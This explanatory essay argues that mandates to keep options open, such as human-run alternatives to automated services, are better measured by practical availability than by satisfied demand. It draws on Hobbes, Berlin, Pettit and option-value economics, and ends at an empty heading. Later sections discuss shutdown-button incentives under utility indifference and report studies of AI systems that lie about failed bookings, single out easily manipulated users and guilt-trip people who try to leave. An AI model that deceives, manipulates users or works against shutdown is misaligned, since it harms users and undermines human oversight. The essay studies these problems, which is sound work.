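# Defining reversibility by the availability of options rather than by satisfied demand

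## What is the difference between keeping an option available and satisfying the demand for it?

Reversibility is the ability to undo a decision after living with it for a while. A town that replaces the clerks in its benefits office with an automated system has made a reversible decision if it could go back to using clerks at a tolerable price. The decision stops being reversible once the clerks have retired, the town has sold the building and nobody remembers how to assess a claim by hand. This can happen without anyone choosing it, and while most residents are content with the automated system.

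The problem is harder when the party that takes over a task is powerful enough to influence what people want afterwards. Leaders of AI companies argued publicly about such handovers in November 2026. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote against a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a bargain in which people lose "all agency and control", according to The Straits Times in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered that he also thought it was a bad idea to turn government over to AI. In the post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* (2026), he distinguished this from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. But a society can hand over particular tasks one by one without ever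 deciding to give up the human way of doing them, and still want to be able to take them back.

One precaution is a mandate, meaning a rule, law or AI objective that requires someone to keep options open. An option is a course of action that a person or society could take, here mostly an alternative to the present arrangement. Exercising an option means taking it up, not just having it. The duty-holder is the party that the mandate binds, such as an AI system, a company or a public body. The duty-holder's obligations depend a great deal on the mandate's wording.

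### Three wordings

The mandate could require satisfied demand, which is the share of people who want an option and succeed in getting it. It could instead require the duty-holder to provide for expected future demand, and so to keep an option according to its option value: what it is worth today to be able to choose the option later, given the chance that someone will want it. Or it could require practical availability. That is the likelihood that an attempt to exercise the option would succeed within stated limits of cost, time and know-how, whether or not anyone wants to try. (Know-how is the practical skill that exercising the option takes, much of which nobody has written down.)

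Satisfied demand can rise while practical availability stays the same. Suppose everyone in a population of 1,000 can use an automated service, but 100 people would rather use one run by humans. The human service has places for 60 people, so satisfied demand is 60%. The duty-holder then persuades the other 40 that they never needed the human service. Satisfied demand rises to 100% because all 60 people who still want the service have a place, even though the number of places hasn't changed.

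| Situation | People who want the service | Places | Satisfied demand | Successes if 100 people tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 60% | 60 |
| The duty-holder adds 40 places | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| The duty-holder persuades the 40 to stop wanting it | 60 | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| It persuades 30 more and closes 30 places | 30 | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Interest doubles and the service stays as it was | 200 | 60 | 30% | 60 |

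Adding 40 places and talking 40 people out of applying produce the same satisfied-demand score, though only the added places would help a person who changed her mind next year. The score can stay perfect while the service shrinks to half its size. If the last 30 people lose interest too, the score becomes zero divided by zero, and a lenient regulator might well treat a service with no places as fully compliant. Conversely, when interest doubles, the score falls by half, although the duty-holder has taken nothing away.

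Persuasion is only one way to reach the perfect score. Demand suppression covers any act by the duty-holder that makes people want an option less, including letting the service become slow and shabby or not mentioning that it exists. Demand can also fall without further effort from the duty-holder. After enough refusals, people may stop wanting what they cannot get. Philosophers and economists call the result an adaptive preference, a preference that changed because the preferred option was out of reach.

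The last column of the table has to use a fixed number of attempts, here 100, because an applicant's chance of getting one of 60 places depends on how many others apply. If the drafters instead based that chance on the number of people who currently wanted the service, it would rise from 60% to 100% as soon as the 40 gave up, and the measure would have the same fault as satisfied demand.

Measuring satisfied demand captures complaints that measuring availability misses. Forty people on a waiting list have a complaint, but the measure of availability is the same whether they exist or not. A public body that wants to know whom it is failing today should count them, but that count is poor evidence of whether people could still change course.

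### The locked tennis court

The dispute over whether an unwanted option matters is much older than automation. According to Gonville & Caius College's *Philosophy in exile*, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes and the bishop John Bramhall, both royalist exiles from the English civil war, debated freedom in 1645 at the Paris house of William Cavendish, then Marquess of Newcastle. They later wrote down their views on whether human choices are free or necessary, and one small example is now better remembered than most of the debate.

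Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of external impediments to action, and a free agent as someone who has not finished deliberating. Bramhall thought these definitions contradicted each other. A man might be deciding whether to play tennis without knowing that the door of the court is locked. He is free by the second definition because he is still deliberating, but not by the first, because the locked door is an external impediment. Hobbes replied that Bramhall had misunderstood the word "impediment". An impediment has to oppose an endeavour, he argued, and a man who has not decided to play is not yet making one, so the door is no impediment to him "till he have a will to play".

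This is hard to fault as a remark about the word "hindered", since nobody would say that a locked court hindered a man who slept all afternoon. But as the table shows, if a mandate used it as its standard, a town could lock every court it owns without hindering anyone, as long as nobody wanted to play.

### Berlin's prisoner

Three centuries later, Isaiah Berlin found the flaw, partly in his own work. He delivered and published *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his inaugural lecture as an Oxford professor, in 1958, according to the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library. It contrasts "positive" liberty, or being one's own master, with "negative" liberty, or not being obstructed by other people. On the negative view, liberty is simply about how many doors are open to the agent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it in *Positive and Negative Liberty*.

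In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin discusses people who escape frustration by giving up their desires. A tyrant threatens a man with prison, the loss of his property, or the exile or death of the people he loves. If the man trains himself to care about none of these, the tyrant loses his hold over him. Berlin compares this to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off and then learning to want nothing that requires a leg. He grants that such self-denial can bring integrity, serenity and spiritual strength, but he denies that it enlarges anyone's liberty and calls it a sublime version of sour grapes.

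Berlin concludes that if liberty were the ability to do what one wishes, then "I need only contract or extinguish my wishes, and I am made free." A prisoner who came to love his cell would count as free. So would people whom a tyrant, or a "hidden persuader" working on customers, had conditioned to give up their original wishes and want the life he designed for them. Berlin calls this "the very antithesis of political freedom", though he concedes that these people may well feel free. Surveying users about their satisfaction would therefore not show whether they had been conditioned or well served.

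Berlin also suggests that closed options produce this retreat on their own. He connects the Stoic ideal in Greece with the fall of the independent democracies to Macedon, and finds similar withdrawals in Rome after the Republic and in the German states after the Thirty Years War. He offers these links as suggestions and does not argue for them in detail, but they describe adaptive preference across a whole society.

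Berlin had himself begun the lecture by defining liberty as the absence of obstacles to a person's desires, which is the kind of definition he was attacking. He withdrew it in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty*, the 1969 collection that reprinted the lecture, for the reason his example of the prisoner illustrates. He instead compared options to doors. In his account, a person's freedom depends on which doors are open, how many there are, how wide they are open and what lies beyond them, and this includes doors that nobody tries to use.

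### The argument step by step

In *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (2009), Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton, turns Berlin's few sentences into an explicit argument. He considers a person choosing between options A and B when someone else has the power to close either door. Written out in full, the argument has six steps.

1. Suppose, with Hobbes, that a person is free in the choice between A and B as long as nobody blocks the option she prefers.
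2. Somebody has closed door B, and she prefers B. By step 1 she is unfree.
3. She now adapts, and comes to prefer A, whose door is open. By step 1 she is free.
4. So she has made herself free merely by changing her preference, while door B stayed closed.
5. But nobody can gain freedom merely by adapting to a closed door.
6. So step 1 is false, and freedom in the choice requires both doors to be open, whichever one she prefers.

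Steps 2 to 4 only apply Hobbes's definition to a case, so if they lead to something that step 5 rules out, the definition must be rejected. The positive half of step 6 needs slightly more argument. If door B is closed, even Hobbes agrees that the person is unfree when she prefers B. By step 5, a change of preference cannot free her, so she is also unfree when she prefers A. The same reasoning applies if door A is closed, so the only situation in which she is free is the one with both doors open.

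The argument therefore depends on step 5, which a determined Hobbesian can reject. On that view, a prisoner who becomes content is no longer unfree, because unfreedom is only frustration. This position is consistent, but it implies that someone who secretly persuades a prisoner to want to stay has freed him. Few people who draft a mandate to protect their ability to change course could accept that. Step 5 also doesn't condemn changes of mind. Someone who tires of tennis doesn't mind being locked out of the court, and step 5 claims only that her loss of interest did not unlock it.

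Pettit also states the disagreement in probabilities. Let P(A) and P(B) be the chances that a person chooses each option, and let P(Int if A) and P(Int if B) be the chances that someone would interfere if she did. On Hobbes's view, she is more likely to be free the lower this sum is:

P(A) × P(Int if A) + P(B) × P(Int if B)

One of the 40 people without a place has two options. Option A is the automated service, which is open to her. Option B is the human one, which would certainly turn her away, and the refusal counts as interference because the duty-holder sets the number of places. If she is equally likely to try either, the sum is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. If persuasion cuts her chance of trying B to one in ten, the sum falls to 0.1, and if she is persuaded never to try B, it falls to zero. P(Int if B) stays at 1 throughout. Berlin's standard requires each of the two interference probabilities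 to be low on its own, so persuasion cannot improve her position under it.

*The instability of freedom as noninterference* (Pettit, 2011) distinguishes two standards of freedom. Hobbes's standard, "nonfrustration", requires that the option a person prefers be accessible, while Berlin's, "noninterference", requires that every option be accessible. Pettit thinks Berlin's standard is still too weak, because an option may be open only through the goodwill of someone who could close it. A mandate to satisfy demand applies Hobbes's standard to a population, and a mandate to keep options practically available is related to Berlin's.

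### What the wording leaves undecided

Practical availability is related to freedom as Berlin and Pettit describe it, but they are concerned with options that other people close off. Pettit expressly sets aside whether the person is able to take the option, while practical availability includes it. A human-run benefits office that no law forbids and no official obstructs is still unavailable if nobody alive can run it. The argument from adaptation applies here too, since losing interest in an option does not make it available, whether someone has blocked it or it has lapsed through neglect. But that argument establishes only that the measure should exclude people's wants. The measure must separately set how much an attempt may cost, how long it may take, how much skill the person must already have, and how many people must be able to try at once. An option that 60 people could exercise within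 a week and one that the whole town could exercise within ten years are both available in some sense, so a mandate that does not specify which is required settles very little.

The tennis court example concerns a single afternoon, whereas a society that wants to be able to change its mind needs the option to be usable on a date nobody can predict. Unused options rarely last without continuing work and expense, so somebody has to decide how many years to pay for their upkeep.

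The argument also doesn't identify which options to keep. Berlin's standard covers every relevant door, so much depends on which doors count as relevant. His image allows some doors to matter more than others because of what lies beyond them, but it gives no way to compare them. The town with the automated benefits office could keep a staffed counter, a paper form, a telephone line, a team trained to assess claims by hand, or the legal power to hire such a team, but it cannot afford to keep them all.

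## Does requiring availability remove the incentive to suppress demand?

Requiring availability removes only the incentive that the score creates. A duty-holder may still prefer fewer people to use an option because serving them is expensive, and rewording the definition doesn't change that.

Suppose again that 100 of the 1,000 residents want the human service, which has 60 places. A regulator enforces the satisfied-demand rule by fining the duty-holder 5 units for each person who wants a place but doesn't get one. (A unit can be money or anything else the duty-holder is trying to accumulate.) The duty-holder loses 200 units for the 40 people without places. Persuading one person to give up on getting a place takes 1 unit, so the duty-holder can spend 40 units to avoid the entire fine and end up 160 units better off.

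Now suppose the regulator switches to availability. It estimates how many of 100 attempts would succeed, whoever makes them, and fines the duty-holder 5 units for each one that would fail. Forty would fail, so the fine is again 200 units. If the duty-holder spends 40 units talking the same 40 people out of wanting a place, 40 attempts would still fail and the fine would stay at 200. The duty-holder can reduce the fine only by adding places.

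Requiring availability also discourages neglect, because attempts to use a neglected service start to exceed the limits on time and cost, and availability falls. Concealment is harder to detect, because an inspector who knows the counter's address gets prompt service, while a resident who has never heard of the counter won't try it. The regulator therefore has to start its test from what an ordinary resident knows.

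### What the duty-holder still saves

Suppose the duty-holder complies and adds the 40 places. All 100 people now use the service, and each takes up staff time or delays other work that the duty-holder cares about. Suppose each use is a loss of 3 units to the duty-holder. Persuading someone not to try is still a loss of only 1 unit and doesn't change the score, so the duty-holder gains 2 units for each person it dissuades.

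Two arrangements would make the duty-holder worse off if it suppressed demand. The regulator could pay it 3 units each time a user exercises the option. Dissuading a user would then save the duty-holder 3 units, but it would forfeit the 3-unit payment and spend 1 unit on persuasion. Alternatively, staff might need to handle real claims to stay competent. The duty-holder would then have to make up for each lost user with drills, and if those drills cost 4 units, they would cost more than the 3 units saved.

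| Arrangement | Exercise avoided | Payment forfeited | Extra drills | Persuasion | Net gain from suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability rule alone | +3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Regulator pays 3 per exercise | +3 | −3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Lost users mean more drills | +3 | 0 | −4 | −1 | −2 |

More generally, let p be the amount by which persuasion lowers the chance that a person exercises the option. Let c be the cost of an exercise, r the regulator's payment, d the extra drills and k the cost of persuasion. Suppression pays when

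p × (c − r − d) > k

The table sets p at 1, meaning that the person would certainly have used the service and now certainly won't. The duty-holder has less reason to persuade someone with a one-in-ten chance of using it, since persuading her saves 0.3 units and costs 1. But if she has that chance every year and one conversation persuades her permanently, the duty-holder is ahead by the fourth year. If persuasion costs only 0.1 units, it is ahead in the first. An AI system that already talks to every resident could probably persuade them at very little cost, so the incentive may be strongest where the duty-holder is an AI.

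Cheap persuasion also leaves less room for error in setting the payment. When persuasion costs 1 unit, any payment above 2 makes suppression a loss, but when it costs 0.1, the payment has to exceed 2.9. If the payment is too high, the duty-holder has a reason to push people towards a counter they don't want. At 5 units per exercise, for example, it makes a profit of 2 on each visit.

The drills deter suppression only if someone enforces them. If nobody checks whether the staff can still assess a claim, the duty-holder can skip the drills and again gain 2 units by suppressing demand. Ordinary use must also be a substitute for drills. An emergency procedure that nobody follows in normal times, for example, needs the same drills however many people say they want it.

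So far the number of places has been fixed. The drafters might instead let the duty-holder size the service to expected demand, since 100 places for 30 people looks wasteful. If holding a place open costs 2 units, losing a user then saves those 2 units as well as the 3 for the exercise. The duty-holder gains 4 units per person by suppressing demand, and still gains 1 after the regulator's payment of 3. The remedy is to base the required capacity on something the duty-holder cannot reduce by discouraging demand, such as the size of the population or the number of people who might have to switch at once.

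A clause that permits closure when demand is low can create a worse incentive. Suppose the duty-holder may close the service once it has fewer than 30 users, and closing saves 100 units of fixed costs. If there are 40 users, it must persuade 11 to leave, at a cost of 11 units. It then gains 89 units, even if the regulator pays the full cost of every exercise of the option. It saves nothing until the eleventh person leaves. The same arithmetic applies to a railway that lets a line run down before applying to close it.

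### Compensation and utility indifference

The 3-unit payment closely resembles a proposal for building AI systems that people can switch off. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would achieve less once off. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a remedy in 2010 called utility indifference. According to *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), the principle is to give a system that shuts down whatever reward it would have expected from carrying on. In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Armstrong adapted the idea to systems whose values people are still choosing, because such systems might otherwise manipulate the choice.

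Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked out the mathematics for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent takes an action a, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts once more. One utility function, U_N, describes its normal work, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. If the programmers press the button, the agent gets U_S plus a correction:

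f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here E stands for the expected value. If normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, the correction is 8, and the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues also prove that if the reward for shutdown is too low, the agent has a reason to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent has a reason to cause it. The agent might do so by behaving so badly that the programmers feel they must press the button.

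In the benefits office, a resident's decision to use the counter corresponds to the press, and the regulator's payment to the correction. A duty-holder that is paid too little talks people out of using the counter, and one that is paid too much talks them into it.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets three requirements for a switch that changes an AI's goal. The AI should want to preserve the switch, and it should not want to prevent or cause its use. The correction does worst on preservation. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes control software for construction machinery. Software that brings the machines to a safe halt on a shutdown command takes slightly more effort to write, so the agent doesn't write it. Suppose runaway machines would lower the value of a shutdown from 2 to −50. The correction would rise from 8 to 60 and keep the total at 10, so the agent would leave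 out the safe halt to save even 0.1.

A regulator that reimburses the duty-holder's actual costs would run into the same difficulty. It would pay 3 units for a visit to a well-run counter and 30 for one to a decayed counter, so the duty-holder would have no reason to prefer the well-run one. An availability score can give it a reason, because the score counts even when nobody turns up. This matters for an agent under utility indifference, which, as *Human Control* (2023) explains, plans as if no shutdown instruction can come. Such an agent would neglect anything that is useful only after a shutdown instruction, but not something that earns it a score in the meantime. The two measures therefore fit together fairly well, since the payment removes the motive to turn people away and the score preserves the motive to keep the option usable.

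The correction has another fault, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the correction raises the value of a press to match. The agent builds the arm because it now expects 10 either way. A duty-holder whose payment depended on its results with everyone else would likewise gain by sending residents to the counter on days when the automated system was failing. A fixed payment of 3 units avoids this, but it will be wrong whenever the true cost changes.

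The compensation must also cover the right losses. In one simple version of utility indifference, the designers calculate compensation only from the moment the system reaches a state in which people can press the button. According to *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, the system may then still have a reason to avoid that state. Similarly, a regulator that paid for completed claims but not for enquiries would give the duty-holder a reason to discourage enquiries.

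The correction also does not cancel incentives that come from elsewhere in the system's goals. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives the example of an agent that makes cars. If pressing or disabling the button happens to increase car production, the agent will do it despite the correction. The proposed remedy is to build the button so that tampering with it uses up substantial physical resources. This raises k in the formula for suppression, which is easier to do when suppression requires tampering with hardware than when it happens through conversation.

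### What happens when people's wants are part of the score

Unlike a human manager, an AI system can learn to suppress demand without first thinking of it and deciding to do it, because training reinforces whatever raises the system's score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions by letting the person's preferences change, partly in response to the system's actions, so the person may rate the same outcome differently before and after the change.

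In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob now rates the exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further exposure at +100. Over any period longer than two steps, a system that maximises the total of the ratings he gives at each moment does best by exposing him every time. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first. If the person's average rating after the influence would be higher than the system could achieve without it, influence becomes optimal over a long enough period. The resident with a one-in-ten chance of using the counter is a similar case, since the system gains from a single act of persuasion year after year.

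They compare eight objectives, which differ in whose ratings count.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Her earlier objections to the influence count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Her first preferences may become locked in, and influence can still pay |
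| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | The system cannot help her improve on that path, and influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often the system may do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | The system is less capable, and some influence pays at once |
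| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and influence can still pay |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Often the system may do nothing at all |

None of the eight is an availability score, but initial reward is the closest, because later changes of mind have no effect on it. A system scored this way can still have a reason to do things that change people's minds, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system scored by his initial preferences urges him to become a poet, which turns him against poetry. His change of mind doesn't raise the score, but it results from his becoming a poet, which does. Under an availability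 rule, a system can still suppress demand in much the same way, to save the 3 units lost each time an option is exercised.

Another approach is to limit influence directly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cap on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in total and another on how far it may shift them in a single step. Both shifts are measured against how her preferences would have developed under a baseline policy. These caps would restrain a duty-holder however easy persuasion became. The baseline is hard to choose, particularly in a town where most residents have never dealt with a human clerk.

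### Evidence that AI systems change what people want

Companies already train systems on objectives that could reward influencing users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender deployed at Pinterest that is rewarded for long-term engagement and for getting people to adopt uses beyond their established interests. The recommender may not be changing anyone's tastes, since it could earn these rewards by finding tastes people already had.

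Experiments with recommenders are hard to interpret for that reason. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), listeners rated songs differently depending on the recommendation cue, particularly when they trusted the system. They gave those ratings only minutes after the cue, so the result doesn't show lasting influence. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how lasting effects in the field can arise without any change in what people want. A temporary boost for one kind of content produces new data about users, and the recommender learns from the data and keeps showing more of that content after the boost ends, which permanently changes people's behaviour.

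The evidence from chatbots is more directly relevant to human alternatives. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect held regardless of people's initial preference, and talking to a person likewise increased the preference for a person. People who use a human service may therefore come to want it more, and an option that loses users may also lose future demand.

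In a 28-day study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT every day. The share who would choose to discuss personal issues with a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. It fell by about 10 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and by 1.5 points among those assigned impersonal ones. Nothing in the study rewarded the chatbot for reducing this preference. Participants only reported their preferences and may not have acted on them.

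In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to use a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or none. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered group came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to treating the chatbot as the equal of friends and family for advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), but they spent as much time with other people as before. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of people who tried all three styles wanted to continue with the flattering one. A developer who trained a chatbot on such choices would therefore unintentionally reward the style that makes friends and family less attractive as advisers.

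Giving up AI seems to change behaviour. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 625 ChatGPT users stopped using AI for one day or two weeks, and the longer break left people less lonely and more sociable. Most had used it for practical tasks, so the chatbot did not have to act as a friend to displace social contact. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), however, neither AI nor human advice changed how participants split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some made it alone. They preferred the AI's advice to the human advice.

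### Evidence that they suppress demand for an alternative

A person can come to prefer AI even if no one has undermined the alternative. Fewer experiments show a system acting against the alternative itself.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a closely related experiment. In it, 2,012 people chose an e-book from titles of which a fifth were randomly designated as sponsored. When an ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot listed them first without being told to promote them, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote them, the figure rose to 61.2%, and adding a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference.

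The chatbots praised the sponsored books almost every time, but praise did not predict which conversations would succeed. The best predictors were warnings and caveats about the other books, followed by perfunctory descriptions of them. The study did not vary these tactics experimentally, so the link may not be causal. Still, the tactics are a recognisable form of demand suppression, and only 22.3% of people noticed any bias. The other books remained just as easy to choose, so an availability score would not have detected the suppression.

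These chatbots were following instructions, which users may be able to counter. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models, and a short request from the user removed the effect in all of them, except when the sponsored products were harmful. But a user has to suspect something before making such a request, and most of the book buyers didn't.

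Some companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, manipulate users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 farewells to popular apps and got a manipulative reply to 37% of them, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint of something the user was about to miss. In controlled chats, replies like these increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity drove the increase, not enjoyment, and the replies made people more inclined to quit the app. The apps therefore delayed exit without reducing the wish to leave, and an availability rule could catch this if it limited how long leaving may take.

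*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to showing a system that learned to suppress demand because doing so raised its score. The researchers trained a small language model on the approval of simulated users. In one task, the user wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or sometimes to ask whether the user really wanted to go, given the weather at the destination. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying and more often discouraged users from going.

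The model could not provide the booking, so it reduced the customer's wish for one, which is a small-scale example of the satisfied-demand problem. If the score had come from test bookings, each failure would have lowered it whether or not the customer still wanted to travel. Williams and colleagues did not train a model on such a score, and another of their results suggests that one would need careful design. When only 2% of the simulated users in a therapy task were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognise and mislead them while treating the rest properly. Test customers might therefore find nothing wrong if they don't resemble the people who are easiest to manipulate.

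## If nobody wants an option, why pay to keep it?

Economists usually answer that somebody may want the option later. Most people who insure a house never make a claim, but few regard the premiums as wasted. Economists have developed this answer in three main ways since the 1960s, and in each the amount worth paying depends on the chance of future demand. A duty-holder that can make future demand less likely can therefore reduce what it has to spend.

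### Three economic reasons to keep an option

In *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, Weisbrod (1964) argued that a service may deserve a subsidy even when its users don't cover its costs. *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) recounts his example of a private park with giant sequoias, whose owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay. If revenue still falls short of costs, the owner closes the park. But some people who aren't visiting now would pay to be able to visit later, and the owner can't charge them for that. Weisbrod called their willingness to pay "option demand", and he included people who would never go. He thought it mattered most for things that people buy rarely and unpredictably, and that are very expensive to restart. A staffed benefits office fits that description well.

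Derek Byerlee put the idea into a formula in 1971. Let p be the chance that a person will want the good X, let y be what she pays to hold the option, and let U be her utility compared with her present position. The most she would pay is the y that solves

p × U(X, −y) + (1 − p) × U(0, −y) = 0

The first term covers the case in which she wants the good and has it, and the second covers the case in which she has paid but doesn't want the good. If p is zero, only the second term remains, so y must also be zero. Reiling and Anderson agree that someone certain never to want the good would pay nothing for the option, though she might pay something just to know that the good exists.

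Krashinsky (1987), in *Option Demand Revisited*, found a flaw in Weisbrod's example. If an owner charges every visitor the most they would pay, nobody is better off for visiting, so being able to visit later is worth nothing either. But real owners can't set prices so exactly, and people who hope to visit one day can leave others to pay, so a market may still close a service worth keeping. Laird, Geurs and Nash, in *Option and non-use values and rail project appraisal*, examined five British rail schemes. They found that option and non-use values were important where the benefits to users were low, and where stations might open or close, but that there were few studies to draw on.

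The second reason is that waiting allows people to learn. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, studied decisions that nobody can undo, such as building on wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the value of waiting in a form that amounts to this:

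E[max(keep, close)] − max(E[keep], E[close])

What the OECD calls quasi-option value is the payoff a decision-maker can expect if she learns the facts before picking the better course, minus the payoff she can expect if she picks now, based on averages. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. The OECD's term helps to distinguish it from Weisbrod's idea.

A hypothetical town will learn next year whether its human benefits service is worth 50 units to each resident, which has a 20% chance, or nothing. Closing the service now would free money and a building worth 15 units next year, while committing to keep it would yield 10 on average. If the town waits, it can keep the service if it proves valuable and close it otherwise, which yields 22 units on average. Waiting is therefore worth 7 units more than closing now, which justifies spending 5 on this year's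 upkeep.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, analyzed a partly hypothetical case of this kind about a wild perennial relative of corn in the mountains of Mexico. They put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.111 billion and those of preserving it at $0.763 billion. Being able to decide later was still worth $0.328 billion, so developing at once made sense only if its immediate advantage exceeded that amount.

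The model assumes that what people learn doesn't depend on the first decision. This fits the corn, because researchers find out what the plant is worth by studying it. It fits the benefits office much less well, because a closed counter produces no evidence about who would have used it, and the duty-holder can influence the evidence while the counter is open. If the duty-holder spends the year talking residents out of using the counter, the resulting low demand will look like evidence that they didn't want it.

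David Kreps supplied a third reason in 1979 with his analysis of "preference for flexibility". A person picks a set of options A now and chooses from it later, when she knows her circumstances. Kreps showed that if her preferences between sets meet certain conditions, she behaves as if she valued each set by

V(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s), taking the best x in A for each s

Here s stands for a state of affairs or a state of mind that a resident might later be in. Suppose her claim may be routine or complicated. For a routine claim, the automated service is worth 10 to her and a clerk is worth 6. For a complicated claim, the automated service is worth 2 and a clerk is worth 10. The automated service alone is worth 10 + 2, or 12. With both services, she can use the better one in each state, so together they are worth 10 + 10, or 20, and the clerk adds 8. If the duty-holder convinces her that her claims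 will always be routine, the second state is no longer counted and the clerk adds nothing.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) note in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* that Kreps later reinterpreted the model as one of unforeseen contingencies. That reading suits a society that can't list its possible reasons for changing course. But even an unforeseen contingency adds value to an option only if somebody would choose that option when the contingency arose.

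### How to make an option worth less

The simplest way to calculate the option's value is to multiply what the human service would be worth to a resident by the chance that she will want it. If the service would be worth 50 units to her and the chance is 20%, the option is worth 10 units. If upkeep is 5 units, a rule that keeps any option worth more than its upkeep would keep this one. But if the duty-holder lowers the chance to 5%, the option's value falls to 2.5 units and the same rule permits closure.

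| Chance of wanting the service | Option value | Value of waiting | Upkeep | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 7 | 5 | Keep |
| 5% | 2.5 | 1.75 | 5 | Close |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 5 | Close |

The clerks are equally competent in the first and last rows. Any duty-holder that has to pay for the upkeep has a reason to move the town toward the last row.

A duty-holder that sincerely tries to maximise option value minus upkeep would not want to move down it, because it would give up a surplus of 5 units for nothing. But it would still gain by steering people's wishes towards whatever is cheap to keep. Suppose a telephone line costs 1 unit to maintain. If residents lose interest in clerks and become as likely to want the telephone line, which they now value at 50, as they were to want clerks, the duty-holder removes the clerks and the surplus it was told to maximise rises from 5 to 9.

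To keep the duty-holder from changing the probability, the law could fix it at 20% when the mandate begins, or a regulator could estimate it from people the duty-holder hasn't influenced. Either would remove the reward for persuasion, as long as the law also protected the figure of 50, because convincing people that clerks are no better than software would also lower the value.

However, a fixed figure goes out of date. People may lose interest in clerks for good reasons, such as the automated service getting better at complicated claims. A town that can't revise its estimate can't use what it learns, and the chance to learn was what made waiting worthwhile. If the law allows a revision every ten years, the duty-holder has a reason to start persuading people in the ninth year that they don't need clerks.

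Finding people the automated system hasn't influenced is harder still. Residents who avoid it probably like clerks more than most people do, and residents of the next town may use a system from the same supplier. People who have never met a clerk could try both services before answering, but their answer might depend on which they tried last, given the effect Shi and colleagues found from a single conversation.

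A legislature could instead require that the chance be treated as at least 15%, whatever the surveys show. The option would then be worth at least 7.5 units, and the town would keep it. But the less the estimate depends on current opinion, the closer the law comes to requiring practical availability outright.

### Reasons that don't depend on demand

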